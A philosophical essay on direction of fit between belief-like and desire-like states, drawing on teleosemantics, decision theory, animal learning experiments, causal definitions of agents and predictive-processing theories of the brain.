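We can state the basic idea of teleosemantics without mentioning biology. Correlation is symmetrical, so a map carries as much information about a town as the town carries about the map. But a mapmaker improves the match by changing the map, while a builder following an architect's plan improves it by changing the building. Perhaps direction of fit depends only on which side a person, or a process such as evolution or learning, selects to improve the match. The detective selects words to match the shopping, and the shopper selects goods to match the words. This comes close to giving Frost a single relation that can hold in two orders.

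Self-fulfilling forecasts are a good test of the criterion. Suppose attendance at a village fair will be 20 plus half the number the local paper forecasts, because people like a crowd. The paper's forecaster knows this and predicts 40, the only number that will turn out to be right. Her forecast affects the attendance, but she chooses the forecast to match the attendance and not the reverse. If 35 people came, her forecast would be mistaken. So the criterion correctly classifies the forecast as belief-like.

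A forecast about a bank is harder to classify. Suppose that when a newspaper predicts the bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and it fails 95 per cent of the time. When the paper predicts the bank will survive, it survives 80 per cent of the time, as it would if nobody saw the forecast. A publisher who cares only about accuracy keeps the forecasting method that scores best, which is one that predicts failure. Although the publisher selects only among forecasts, the winning method is more accurate because its prediction makes the bank more likely to fail.

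We therefore have to ask how the selected item improves the match, as well as which side varies. A sealed forecast would show the difference, because a prediction of failure would then be right only 20 per cent of the time. Shea draws the same distinction in his definitions. If the method survives because its predictions make banks fail, those predictions have directive content. They are also still predictions, because readers use them to decide what to do with their money, and they are mistaken if the bank survives. The forecast can acquire its directive role without anyone *wanting* the bank to fail.

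### Useful falsehoods and unfulfilled desires

Frost objected that natural selection can't supply the standard for belief, because false beliefs can help a creature survive. Some of these cases are easy to explain. Vervet monkeys may give many false eagle alarms for each real one, but the false alarms only waste their time, and the call is useful because of the few times there is an eagle. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water by luck, not because its belief about the stream has fulfilled its function.

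The difficult cases are beliefs that are useful *because* they are false. Perhaps natural selection has disposed people to believe before a battle that they won't be injured, even when they probably will be, because the belief stops them from flinching. If the belief's function is to prevent flinching, it seems to serve that function perfectly well when it is false.

Papineau replies that such a belief has a special purpose as well as the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to help satisfy desires. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who wants above all to remain unhurt. Cuthbert joins the battle because he has come to believe that he won't be injured. He is then injured. His belief has served its special purpose by getting him to fight, but it hasn't satisfied his desire to remain unhurt, which it could have done only by being true.

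The special purpose depends on the normal one, so putting the normal purpose first is not an arbitrary way to get the right answer. The belief gets Cuthbert to fight only because he relies on it, as he relies on his other beliefs, to work out how to stay safe.

Unfulfilled desires raise a similar problem. Many desires are never satisfied, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can't be. Millikan compares desires to the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Likewise, a desire can have a function that it rarely performs. But some desires may be useful even though people almost never fulfil them. Suppose the desire to be the most admired person in the village spread because it made people work hard, and the few who came first did no better than the rest. Its function would then seem to be to produce hard work, which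 is not what these people want.

Papineau can't answer this in quite the same way, because he explains the normal purpose of beliefs by what satisfies desires, so he must first settle what satisfies desires. He could say that the desire leads people to do whatever they *believe* will win them admiration. If they became convinced that idleness was more admired, they would stop working so hard. That is a good reason to think they want admiration, but it rests on how the desire now combines with their beliefs, not on the effect that made the desire spread.

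## Can the two kinds of state be read off an agent's behaviour or structure?

If villagers who work hard for admiration would turn idle once they thought idleness was more admired, we can tell what they want from what they would do, without knowing how the desire spread. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire by what people are inclined to do, in a 1984 passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). For him, a person wants p if she is inclined to do things that would lead to p in a world where her beliefs were true. She believes p if she is inclined to do things that would get her what she wants in a world where p and her other beliefs were true.

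The definitions of belief and desire each mention the other state, so behaviour can show only that a combination of beliefs and desires fits it. If Ana leaves the mushrooms on her plate, she may think they are poisonous and want to live, or think they are delicious and want Ben to have them. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the same point about animals, whose behaviour shows what they want only if we know what they think, and vice versa.

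Observing more of an agent's behaviour narrows down what it might believe and want. If Ana snatches the plate away when Ben reaches for it, she wasn't being generous. But even a complete record of someone's preferences may not settle what they believe and how much they want things.

### What a complete set of preferences leaves open

The decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which David Lewis used in his proof about desire and belief, makes the problem precise. An agent ranks propositions by their value, and the value of a proposition is a probability-weighted average over the ways it could be true. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) explains which rankings such averages can produce, and how far a ranking determines the agent's probabilities and values.

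Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or wet, and Ana cares about nothing else. Here are two accounts of her mind.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Wet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First account: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First account: value | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second account: probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second account: value | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

On the first account, she thinks sun and rain equally likely and cares about them equally. On the second, she thinks sun three times as likely as rain, but dreads rain three times as much as she would enjoy sun. The second account gives "sunny or cloudy" a value of (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0) ÷ 5/6 = 2/5. The other values can be calculated the same way.

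| What Ana might learn | Value on the first account | Value on the second account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will be sunny | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Cloudy | 0 | 0 |
| Sunny or wet | 0 | 0 |
| Sunny, cloudy or wet | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy or wet | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Wet | −1 | −2 |

The two columns rank the seven propositions in the same order, with the same ties, so we can't tell from Ana's preferences which account is right.

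A ranking of seven items is short, and one might expect a longer one to remove the ambiguity. It doesn't. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's result for the case in which every proposition divides into more specific ones without end. Suppose probabilities P and values U yield a certain ranking. Then P′ and U′ yield the same ranking if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition A,

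P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d)

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) ÷ (cU(A) + d)

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, which keeps the values in the same order. Second, cU(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a necessarily true proposition, so the probabilities still add up to 1. Third, cU(A) + d must be greater than 0 for every A, which keeps the probabilities positive.

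Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1 turns the first account of Ana into the second. In her case d has to be 1, but c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability she gives to sun could be anything between 0 and 2/3. Her probability for cloud stays at 1/3, because a cloudy day is exactly as welcome to her as no news.

Extra assumptions can restore a unique answer. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for Ana, c must be 0, since any other number would make some probability negative. Her probabilities are then fixed, and her values are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. But Broome admits that it isn't clear what a person's preferences would have to be like for this assumption to hold.

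*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions that one can also take some judgements of probability as basic. If Ana judges sun and rain equally likely, the second account is wrong. This test is sensible, but it uses evidence about her beliefs that doesn't come from her preferences.

Leonard Savage's rival theory requires more preferences, including preferences between gambles. We might offer Ana an ice cream if it is sunny or an ice cream if it is wet, and conclude from her choice which weather she thinks is more likely. Some of the gambles this method needs are impossible because they attach outcomes to events that couldn't cause them. As Broome points out, a coin toss can't determine tomorrow's weather. The method also assumes that the prize is worth the same in every state of the world, but Ana may choose the ice cream for a sunny day because ice cream is nicer in the sun. According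 to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Savage's unique probabilities depend on this assumption.

Belief and desire still play different roles. On both accounts, Ana prefers sun to cloud and cloud to rain, and her probabilities weight her values. But her preferences don't determine how much of her attitude to the weather comes from expecting sun and how much from dreading rain.

In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr 2021), Rohin Shah gives a further reason to look beyond behaviour. We may have predicted an AI system's behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, but he argues that this success alone gives us no reason to expect the same predictions to hold in new circumstances. We also need to know something about what produces the behaviour.

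### Changing the world and changing the state

If we can get at an agent's internal states, we can try an experiment with two steps:

1. Change the world, leave the state alone, and see whether the state comes to match.
2. Change the state and see whether the world comes to match it.

A belief-like state should pass only the first step, and a desire-like state only the second. The first step resembles Smith's test, but we change the world itself instead of introducing a contrary perception, so we don't have to define perception without mentioning belief.

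The two kinds of state are easiest to tell apart in a thermostat. Suppose the dial and the room are both at 20 degrees. If someone opens a window and the room cools to 16, the sensor reading falls to match the room, but the dial stays where it is. If someone turns the dial up to 23, the boiler runs until the room matches the dial.

Changing the reading also affects the room. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, the reading rises, the boiler switches off and the room gets colder, which moves the room's temperature further from the reading. So in the second step we have to ask whether the world comes to *match* the state, not just whether it changes.

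In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal (that the room should be all right). He thought that simple cases help us work out what ascribing a belief involves, though he didn't think we need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand how it works.

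The beliefs McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat depend on how the sensor reading compares with the dial setting. If someone turns the dial up to 25, the thermostat comes to "believe" that the room is too cold, although the air hasn't changed. This state also switches on the boiler, so it resembles the bee dance, which both describes and directs. The reading and the dial setting are closer to a separate belief and desire than anything in McCarthy's list.

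Many philosophers would refuse to call the thermostat's reading a belief or its dial setting a desire. Daniel Dennett ties belief to successful interpretation, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that he also requires the interpretation to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat fails this requirement because its wiring diagram explains everything it does. But the reading and the dial setting could still have opposite directions of fit, since the detective's list and the shopper's list do, and neither list is a state of mind.

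Other states pass both steps or neither.

| State | When the world changes, does the state follow? | When the state changes, does the world follow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reading | yes | no |
| Thermostat dial | no | yes |
| Time on a departure board | yes | yes |
| Gauge stuck at 20 degrees | no | no |

At a small station, a clerk changes the departure board when a train is running late, and drivers leave at the time on the board. If a fallen tree delays the 9.00 until 9.20, the clerk puts up 9.20, and if the clerk puts up 9.20 by mistake, the driver waits until then. The board passes both steps of the test, as does Millikan's example of an intention to catch a train. But two interlocking gears also pass, since turning either one turns the other, and neither gear represents anything. So the test applies only to things we already have reason to regard as representations.

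The test can't tell apart the states that pass neither step, which include a detective's assumption that the butler is innocent, Fred's obstinate belief that it won't rain, and a woman's wish that yesterday's picnic had been dry. It also has trouble with ordinary beliefs about things out of sight. If someone closes the bedroom window while Ana is downstairs, her belief about it doesn't change. We would have to say that her belief would change to match if she were well placed to notice, and then explain "well placed" without assuming that her belief would change.

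Most importantly, the test can't identify error. A gauge stuck at 20 in a room at 15 is wrong about the temperature, but the test can show only that the gauge doesn't follow the room. If the boiler breaks down, the room stays cold whatever the dial is set to, so the dial fails the second step, though we would naturally say that the heating has failed and the dial still calls for 20 degrees. A gauge that always reads three degrees too high passes the first step because it follows the room perfectly, but the test can't show whether it misrepresents the temperature or correctly represents the temperature plus three.

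A designer's purpose or a history of selection would provide the missing standard. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley thinks that an animal can have its own reasons for what it does without full conceptual abilities, but only if it can make mistakes. On this view, learning that one thing follows another isn't enough to show that an animal has reasons.

### Changing what a rat wants and what it can do

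Psychologists rarely have direct access to an animal's beliefs and desires, but they can try to change them one at a time. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the two combine rationally to produce it. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defend this proposal against Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff. Heyes and Dickinson think we need some such condition because we so readily see beliefs and desires everywhere, even in sunflowers turning to the light.

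Their desire criterion is that the animal should act differently when the outcome becomes more or less valuable to it, and their belief criterion is that it should act differently when the action no longer causes the outcome.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, provided the model for testing the first criterion. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the experimenters created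 the aversion by injecting rats with lithium chloride to make them ill after eating the food.

In the test, the lever was back but produced no food. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. The food had to be left out because otherwise each press would have produced something the rats disliked, and they could have learned to stop by trial and error. They had never experienced pressing the lever and getting a food they disliked, so they seem to have combined what they had learned about the lever with their new attitude to the food. Later sessions confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

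The illness may have changed only the rats' desire for the food, or it may have given them a new belief, that this food makes them sick. Balleine and colleagues report a way to tell these explanations apart. If the food had become a sign of illness, a single pairing of sugar solution with illness should have reduced lever pressing. In several experiments, it did so only in rats that had tasted the sugar again afterwards. So the rats apparently had to experience their new disgust before it affected how hard they would work.

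But another psychologist, Robert Rescorla, found a reduction without any second tasting. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to do two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar. Eight became ill straight after the sugar, and the other eight became ill six hours later, when the illness had no effect on the sugar's value. The next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

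"The rat's desire for sugar" may not refer to a single state that drives everything the rat does to get sugar. Balleine and colleagues suggest that signals of food strongly affect actions close to the reward, while earlier actions depend on how good the animal has found the reward to be. A philosopher who defines desire by its role in producing action would have to choose between these processes or count both as desire.

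### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The desire criterion isn't enough by itself. A rat might press the lever less because the lever has been paired with the food so often that both have lost their appeal, rather than because the rat believes that pressing produces the food. Testing the belief criterion requires changing what pressing does.

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. Each second, the apparatus delivered water with one probability if the rat had pressed and another if it hadn't. The difference between the two probabilities measures how much pressing helps. If water comes with a probability of 0.1 after a press and never without one, the difference is 0.1. If water also comes with a probability of 0.1 without a press, the difference is 0 and pressing gains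 the rat nothing. Presses are still followed by water as often as before, so if each reward simply strengthened pressing, the rats should have carried on. But they pressed less when pressing stopped making a difference.

Free water may just make rats less thirsty or distract them from the lever. Later designs address this by using two rewards. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions, each producing a different juice. When the experimenters then provided free juice, the marmosets performed an action less if the free juice was the one it produced than if it was the other juice. Since both conditions involved free juice, distraction can't explain the difference. It is harder to rule out that the monkeys had grown tired of one flavour.

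Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and eventually stopped. The signal then led to food again, so the pigeon went back to pecking and lost the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

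Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that its approach brings food, because it gets food often enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon gets food only when it doesn't peck, and that getting this food is what starts it pecking again. If the pigeon pecked in order to get food, only food that followed a peck would encourage it to peck again. The cycle makes sense if pigeons peck at whatever signals food.

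A negative result in a single experiment is weaker evidence. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry should change how much they want a sugar solution. But when Dickinson and a colleague tried this, the rats' behaviour changed only if they had previously had a chance to consume sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, thirst had not yet changed what the rats wanted, so their unchanged behaviour was not a failure to act on their desires. Heyes and Dickinson therefore offer their criteria as useful in practice and don't claim that any one experiment is decisive.

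### The challenge from habits

Heavily trained rats often keep pressing a lever for a food they no longer want. Psychologists usually say that a habit has replaced goal-directed action. The rat looks exactly as it did when it met both criteria for goal-directed action, so we can't tell from watching it press whether a belief and a desire are guiding it.

People have habits like this too. A man who moved house last month may drive to his old address after work. He wants to get home and knows where he lives, but neither state controls his driving. It would be wrong to conclude that he believes he still lives at the old address. The two criteria therefore show which states guide a particular action, not which states the agent has. The overtrained rat, for example, may still dislike the food, and will leave it uneaten if it gets any.

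*Hierarchical Action Control* points out that habits are also hard to demonstrate, even though theories of habit describe clearly what one is. Part of the difficulty is that experimenters have to infer a habit from the absence of a change, which can have other causes. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that many experiments have not reduced the value of the reward enough. In one of them, smokers had a cigarette before the test, which reduced their craving, but a cue for tobacco still prompted them to work for more. Regardless of the cue, they chose to work for tobacco more than 40 per cent of the time. This may have been sensible, since smokers know that they will soon want another cigarette.

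Habits count against any definition that treats all learned, useful behaviour as the product of a belief and a desire, but they don't show that the distinction between the two is mistaken. On Stalnaker's definitions, a driver who heads for his old address out of habit has some disposition to act as though he still lived there, and we have to weigh that disposition against the rest of what he would do.

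### Finding an agent's goal by experiment

Hammond changed what an action did and watched whether the rats adapted. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of experiment into a general definition. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

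In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3.

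Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1. A mouse that knows this will go left. If the experimenter instead leaves the cheese where it was but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose, the mouse should also go left, to slip to the right. These changes in its choice show that the mouse is an agent.

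To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, the experimenter breaks some of the causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, changes to the ice don't affect its choice, so it cared about its position only as a means. The mouse responds to changes in the cheese's location as long as its choice has any effect on whether it gets the cheese. Since getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, it counts as the mouse's goal.

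Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system, given five assumptions:

- The decisions and goals of different agents form separate groups, with no goal in common.
- Agents choose the best available action under every change the experimenter makes.
- When two options are equally good, an agent always settles the tie in the same way.
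- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

An agent can choose the best action after a change only if it has found out about the change. If the cheese moves and the mouse still goes right, the mouse may not know that the cheese has moved, or it may not want cheese. The second assumption rules out ignorance, so the experiment can reveal a desire-like goal only by taking the corresponding beliefs for granted.

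The definition also doesn't require the mouse to have separate beliefs and desires. A mouse with an inborn table that paired every arrangement of ice and cheese with "left" or "right" would meet the definition, as long as it had information about which arrangement it was in. Its goal would be a pattern in its choices, and it might have no internal state that represents cheese as something to get.

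Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent, even though its dial passes the two-step test for a desire-like state. Their reason is that if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. This suggests that the purpose we see in a device may lie mostly in how it came about.

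The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse left out whether it gets the cheese, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a model that leaves out the cheese is a poor model of the mouse, and adding the variable corrects it. It would be more worrying if the procedure gave different results for two equally detailed models.

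*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that this can happen. The procedure needs special variables for *how* other things depend on their causes, such as how slippery the ice is. The paper objects that a model with these variables can contain an agent while essentially the same model without them does not. It also favours measuring goal-directedness by degree over classifying systems as agents or non-agents. A graded measure would suit the overtrained rat, which may adapt slowly or only a little.

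### Recovering a model of the world from what an agent does

Kenton and colleagues take an agent's knowledge for granted and look for its goal, but one can also infer the knowledge after supplying the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The proof uses the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does given a goal and everything that has happened so far.

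Imagine a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We let an agent choose between two goals: that the door opens at most r times in ten pushes, or that it opens more than r times. If r is 2, an agent that knows how often the door opens will choose "more than 2". If r is 9, it will choose "at most 9". If it always picks the likelier goal, it will switch when r reaches 7. We can infer from this switch that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes, without asking the agent or looking inside it.

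The theorem covers every action in every situation. It assumes that the world has finitely many states and at least two available actions, that the agent can observe the current state completely, and that the next state depends only on the current one and the action taken. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal with up to n successive parts, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the estimate we get from the agent's policy will be wrong by at most

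√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose the true probability is 1/2, and the agent achieves goals with up to 101 parts (n = 101) at least half as often as the best possible agent would (δ = 1/2). The estimate is then off by at most 0.1. Longer goals make the estimate more accurate. The theorem allows agents to know little about very rare events, since an error that is small in absolute terms can be large compared with a tiny probability.

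Agents that care only about the next moment are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. To open the door on its next move, the agent only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, not how often pushing works. It needs to know more only when it plans several steps ahead.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents that broke one of the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, though the test used only a small, fully visible world.

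Their result is compatible with the ambiguity in Ana's preferences. Papineau compared finding out what someone believes and wants to solving one equation with two unknowns. Richens and colleagues remove one unknown by giving the agent its goals and assuming that it pursues them competently. They note that researchers can also do the opposite and work out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a known environment.

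They therefore recover the truth about the environment, to the extent that competent behaviour depends on it. This differs from Savage's theory, which can fit probabilities and values even to an agent that acts at random. Recovering the truth also differs from finding out what the agent *believes*, because beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

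The theorem is little help in deciding whether the agent has separate belief-like and desire-like parts. It assumes that goals are separate, because the agent receives them as an input. It does show that information about the world is somewhere in the policy, but Richens and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, the policy could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and every history. The facts about the sticky door would then be spread over millions of entries, and no single state would change when someone oiled the hinges.

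Real agents are unlikely to work like this, because such a table would be too big to store or learn. But this argument from efficiency doesn't guarantee that their belief-like and desire-like states are cleanly divided. *Agent* gives a structural account of agents that lists a model of the world and a representation of values as separate parts, but it allows that real systems may mix their parts.

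To find out, we have to apply the two-step test inside the agent. We could alter the state that seems to represent the door as sticky and see whether the agent then treats the door as easy to open, whatever it is trying to do. Richens and colleagues report that researchers already do something similar with neural networks, for instance by altering a network's internal record of a board game and checking that it plays as though the position had changed. If altering the door state changed how the agent fetched water but not how it escaped from a fire, that state would be less like a belief about the door and more like part of a habit of fetching water.

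## Does a system that only reduces prediction error have desires?

The two-step test distinguishes states that change to match the world from states that change the world to match them. According to predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience, a brain may need only one kind of state, the prediction. The brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. It works to reduce the difference, which is called the prediction error.

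A system can reduce prediction error in two ways. It can revise its expectation, as in perception, when someone sips coffee that she expected to be tea. Or it can act to change its input. To raise an arm, on this theory, the brain predicts the sensations that a raised arm would produce. Because the arm is still down, this prediction is wrong, and reflexes correct the error by lifting the arm. This second process is called active inference, although many writers now use that name for the whole theory. "Expecting" something here means only assigning it a high probability, which need not involve conscious thought.

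A single process therefore seems to serve as both belief and desire. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe how the theory explains a hungry rat pressing a lever. The rat expects not to be hungry in the future, so it expects to press the lever, and it presses because of that expectation. This explanation includes no desire for food. Both supporters and critics call this picture of the mind, without goals, drives or rewards, a "desert landscape".

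### An expectation of 37 degrees

Suppose a system expects its temperature to be 37 degrees, but its sensor reads 35. How far it revises its estimate depends on how much confidence, or precision, it gives to each number. (Precision is one divided by the variance.) Let η be the expected temperature, s the sensed temperature and μ the system's current estimate, with precisions π_η and π_s. If the errors follow bell curves, and we leave out constants, the system minimises a quantity called free energy:

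F = ½[π_s(s − μ)² + π_η(μ − η)²]

The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the sensor reading, and the second grows as it moves away from the expectation. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, derive sums of squared errors like this one, and *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) uses a longer sum for an agent that responds to light. The estimate that makes F smallest is a weighted average:

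μ = (π_s s + π_η η) ÷ (π_s + π_η)

If the expectation and the sensor reading are equally precise, the estimate moves from 37 to 36. If the expectation is nine times as precise, the estimate moves only to (35 + 9 × 37) ÷ 10 = 36.8. With a sensor precision of 1, F is 2 before the system revises its estimate. Revision cuts F to 1 in the first case but only to 1.8 in the second. The system has to remove the rest by acting, perhaps by shivering or moving somewhere warmer until the sensor reads 37.

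Buckley and colleagues also describe an agent whose model prescribes a desired temperature, and they say that such expectations in effect encode the organism's desires. But two numbers in the formula could count as what the system "expects". The estimate μ changes whenever the reading does, while η stays at 37, like a thermostat setting. The system reduces only one quantity, but it does so by adjusting μ to fit the temperature and adjusting the temperature to fit η.

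### The handshake robot

An attendee at an artificial life conference described a robot designed to shake hands. It had an initial expectation about how a handshake would go, and a single parameter determined how far it revised this expectation once it was holding a person's hand. At a low setting it did not revise the expectation and its grip was firm and forceful, while at a high setting it revised the expectation completely and its grip was passive and weak.

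The account suggests that the parameter sets the direction of fit. Beliefs and desires would then both describe ways the world could be, and would differ only in how readily they change. Many states would lie between the two extremes.

Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, experimented with a humanoid robot that has a comparable parameter, though a larger value makes this robot stiffer. The parameter, w, sets how heavily the robot's estimate is penalised for departing from its trained expectations. They trained the robot to make certain arm movements and switch between them in certain ways. An experimenter then took hold of the robot and tried to push it from one movement into another, which took more force when w was larger.

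But the experimenter also needed more force to push the robot into a switch it had never learned than into a familiar one. So its resistance depended on what it had learned as well as on w. It also depends on the motors. The robot predicts the next angle of each joint, and a separate controller drives the joint towards that angle. *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction* makes a similar distinction between how easily a robot gives way physically and how easily its internal representation does.<br>

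That 2019 paper calls these physical and cognitive compliance, and a robot could have either without the other. A robot with weak motors and a low setting of the parameter would neither revise its expectation nor move the other person's hand. The low setting stops the expectation from changing to fit the world, but something else has to make the world fit the expectation.

### Is direction of fit a matter of degree?

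The same point is clearer in the temperature formula. If action follows the slope of F, the push to warm up is π_s(μ − s), the sensor's precision times the gap between estimate and reading.

| Precision of the expectation (37) | Precision of the sensor (35) | Revised estimate | F before and after revision | Push to warm up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 2, then 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 36.8 | 2, then 1.8 | 1.8 |
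| 1 | 9 | 35.2 | 18, then 1.8 | 1.8 |

The precisions are swapped between the last two rows. One system's estimate hardly moves and the other's moves almost all the way to the reading, yet both have the same push to warm up. So the ratio of the precisions can't by itself make the expectation of 37 desire-like. An expectation that resists revision does produce a firmer grip in a robot whose motors respond only to the size of the gap, but that effect depends on the robot's design.

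Resisting evidence against a belief isn't enough to make it desire-like. Fred is certain that it won't rain, but he does nothing to keep the rain away. Strongly held religious beliefs might seem to lie between belief and desire, since people also reshape their surroundings to suit them. But a missionary who converts her neighbours isn't making it true that God exists, though she may be satisfying a desire that other people share her belief.

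A believer may also want to keep her belief. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models this by giving an agent preferences about its own beliefs as well as the usual preferences about what it observes. When evidence arrives, the agent weighs its preference for a belief against a penalty for departing from its earlier view. This can explain why a belief resists change without treating the belief as a desire, because the model includes both the belief and a preference about it.

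Desires can change too, as when someone comes to like olives after eating them several times. That doesn't make the desire belief-like, because finding no olives in the fridge is still no reason to stop wanting them.

How far a state is revised in response to prediction error and how strongly it drives action both come in degrees. Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, allows that direction of fit may also be a matter of degree, with many cases in the middle. He points out that we would still be using the distinction, since the scale would run from states that work as goals to states that work as descriptions. But a state is not halfway along that scale just because its value is a compromise. If the sensor is right, an estimate of 36 is still a description, but one that is wrong by one degree.

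### Are desires a kind of prediction?

Andy Clark rejects the "desert landscape" view that a theory built on predictions has no room for desires. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), he argues that desires emerge as webs of prior expectations, some of which can bring about action. On this account, a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains that the predictions Clark has in mind are counterfactual, because they concern what we would observe if we acted. Such a prediction is belief-like because it represents what an action would lead to, and desire-like because it is poised to cause that action. Its precision determines how strongly it motivates the action.

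Yon and colleagues object that one state can't act as both a belief and a desire at once. Someone reaching for a mug has to register that her hand is still by her side while aiming to have it round the mug. A single prediction that her hand is round the mug can drive the movement only if it has high precision, and the brain must then give less weight to the evidence that her hand is somewhere else. They call this trade-off zero-sum. But people monitor their movements as they make them, and can correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it.

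In a note to *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein 2018), Colin Klein considers a more direct version of the problem. If we perceive whatever the brain currently predicts, and predictions of success cause our actions, then we act because we hallucinate that we have already reached our goal, a conclusion Klein calls absurd.

In the third row of the table, the estimate is 35.2, which is nearly accurate, and the system still has a strong push to warm up. So one could reply to Yon and colleagues that the system doesn't have to ignore its sensor in order to act. But this works only because the system keeps its expectation of 37 separate from its estimate of the current temperature, and these are the two states that Yon and colleagues say it needs.

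Shea's commentary on Clark's earlier work shows that the two states can differ in direction of fit even if both are still predictions, as Clark could reply. Perception and action may use the same computation, which reduces the difference between a prediction and an input. In perception, the brain changes the prediction, and the error can disappear without any movement. In action, the brain holds the prediction fixed as a target, and the error remains until the body moves. Similarly, a shopper and a detective can both carry a list with the word "butter" on it, though the lists differ in direction of fit.

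The disagreement is therefore partly about how to classify states. If brains store targets and estimates in the same format, Clark is right that they are made of the same stuff, but they are still two kinds of state if we classify them by functional role. Direction of fit has always been a distinction of functional role, so a common format wouldn't show that desires don't exist.

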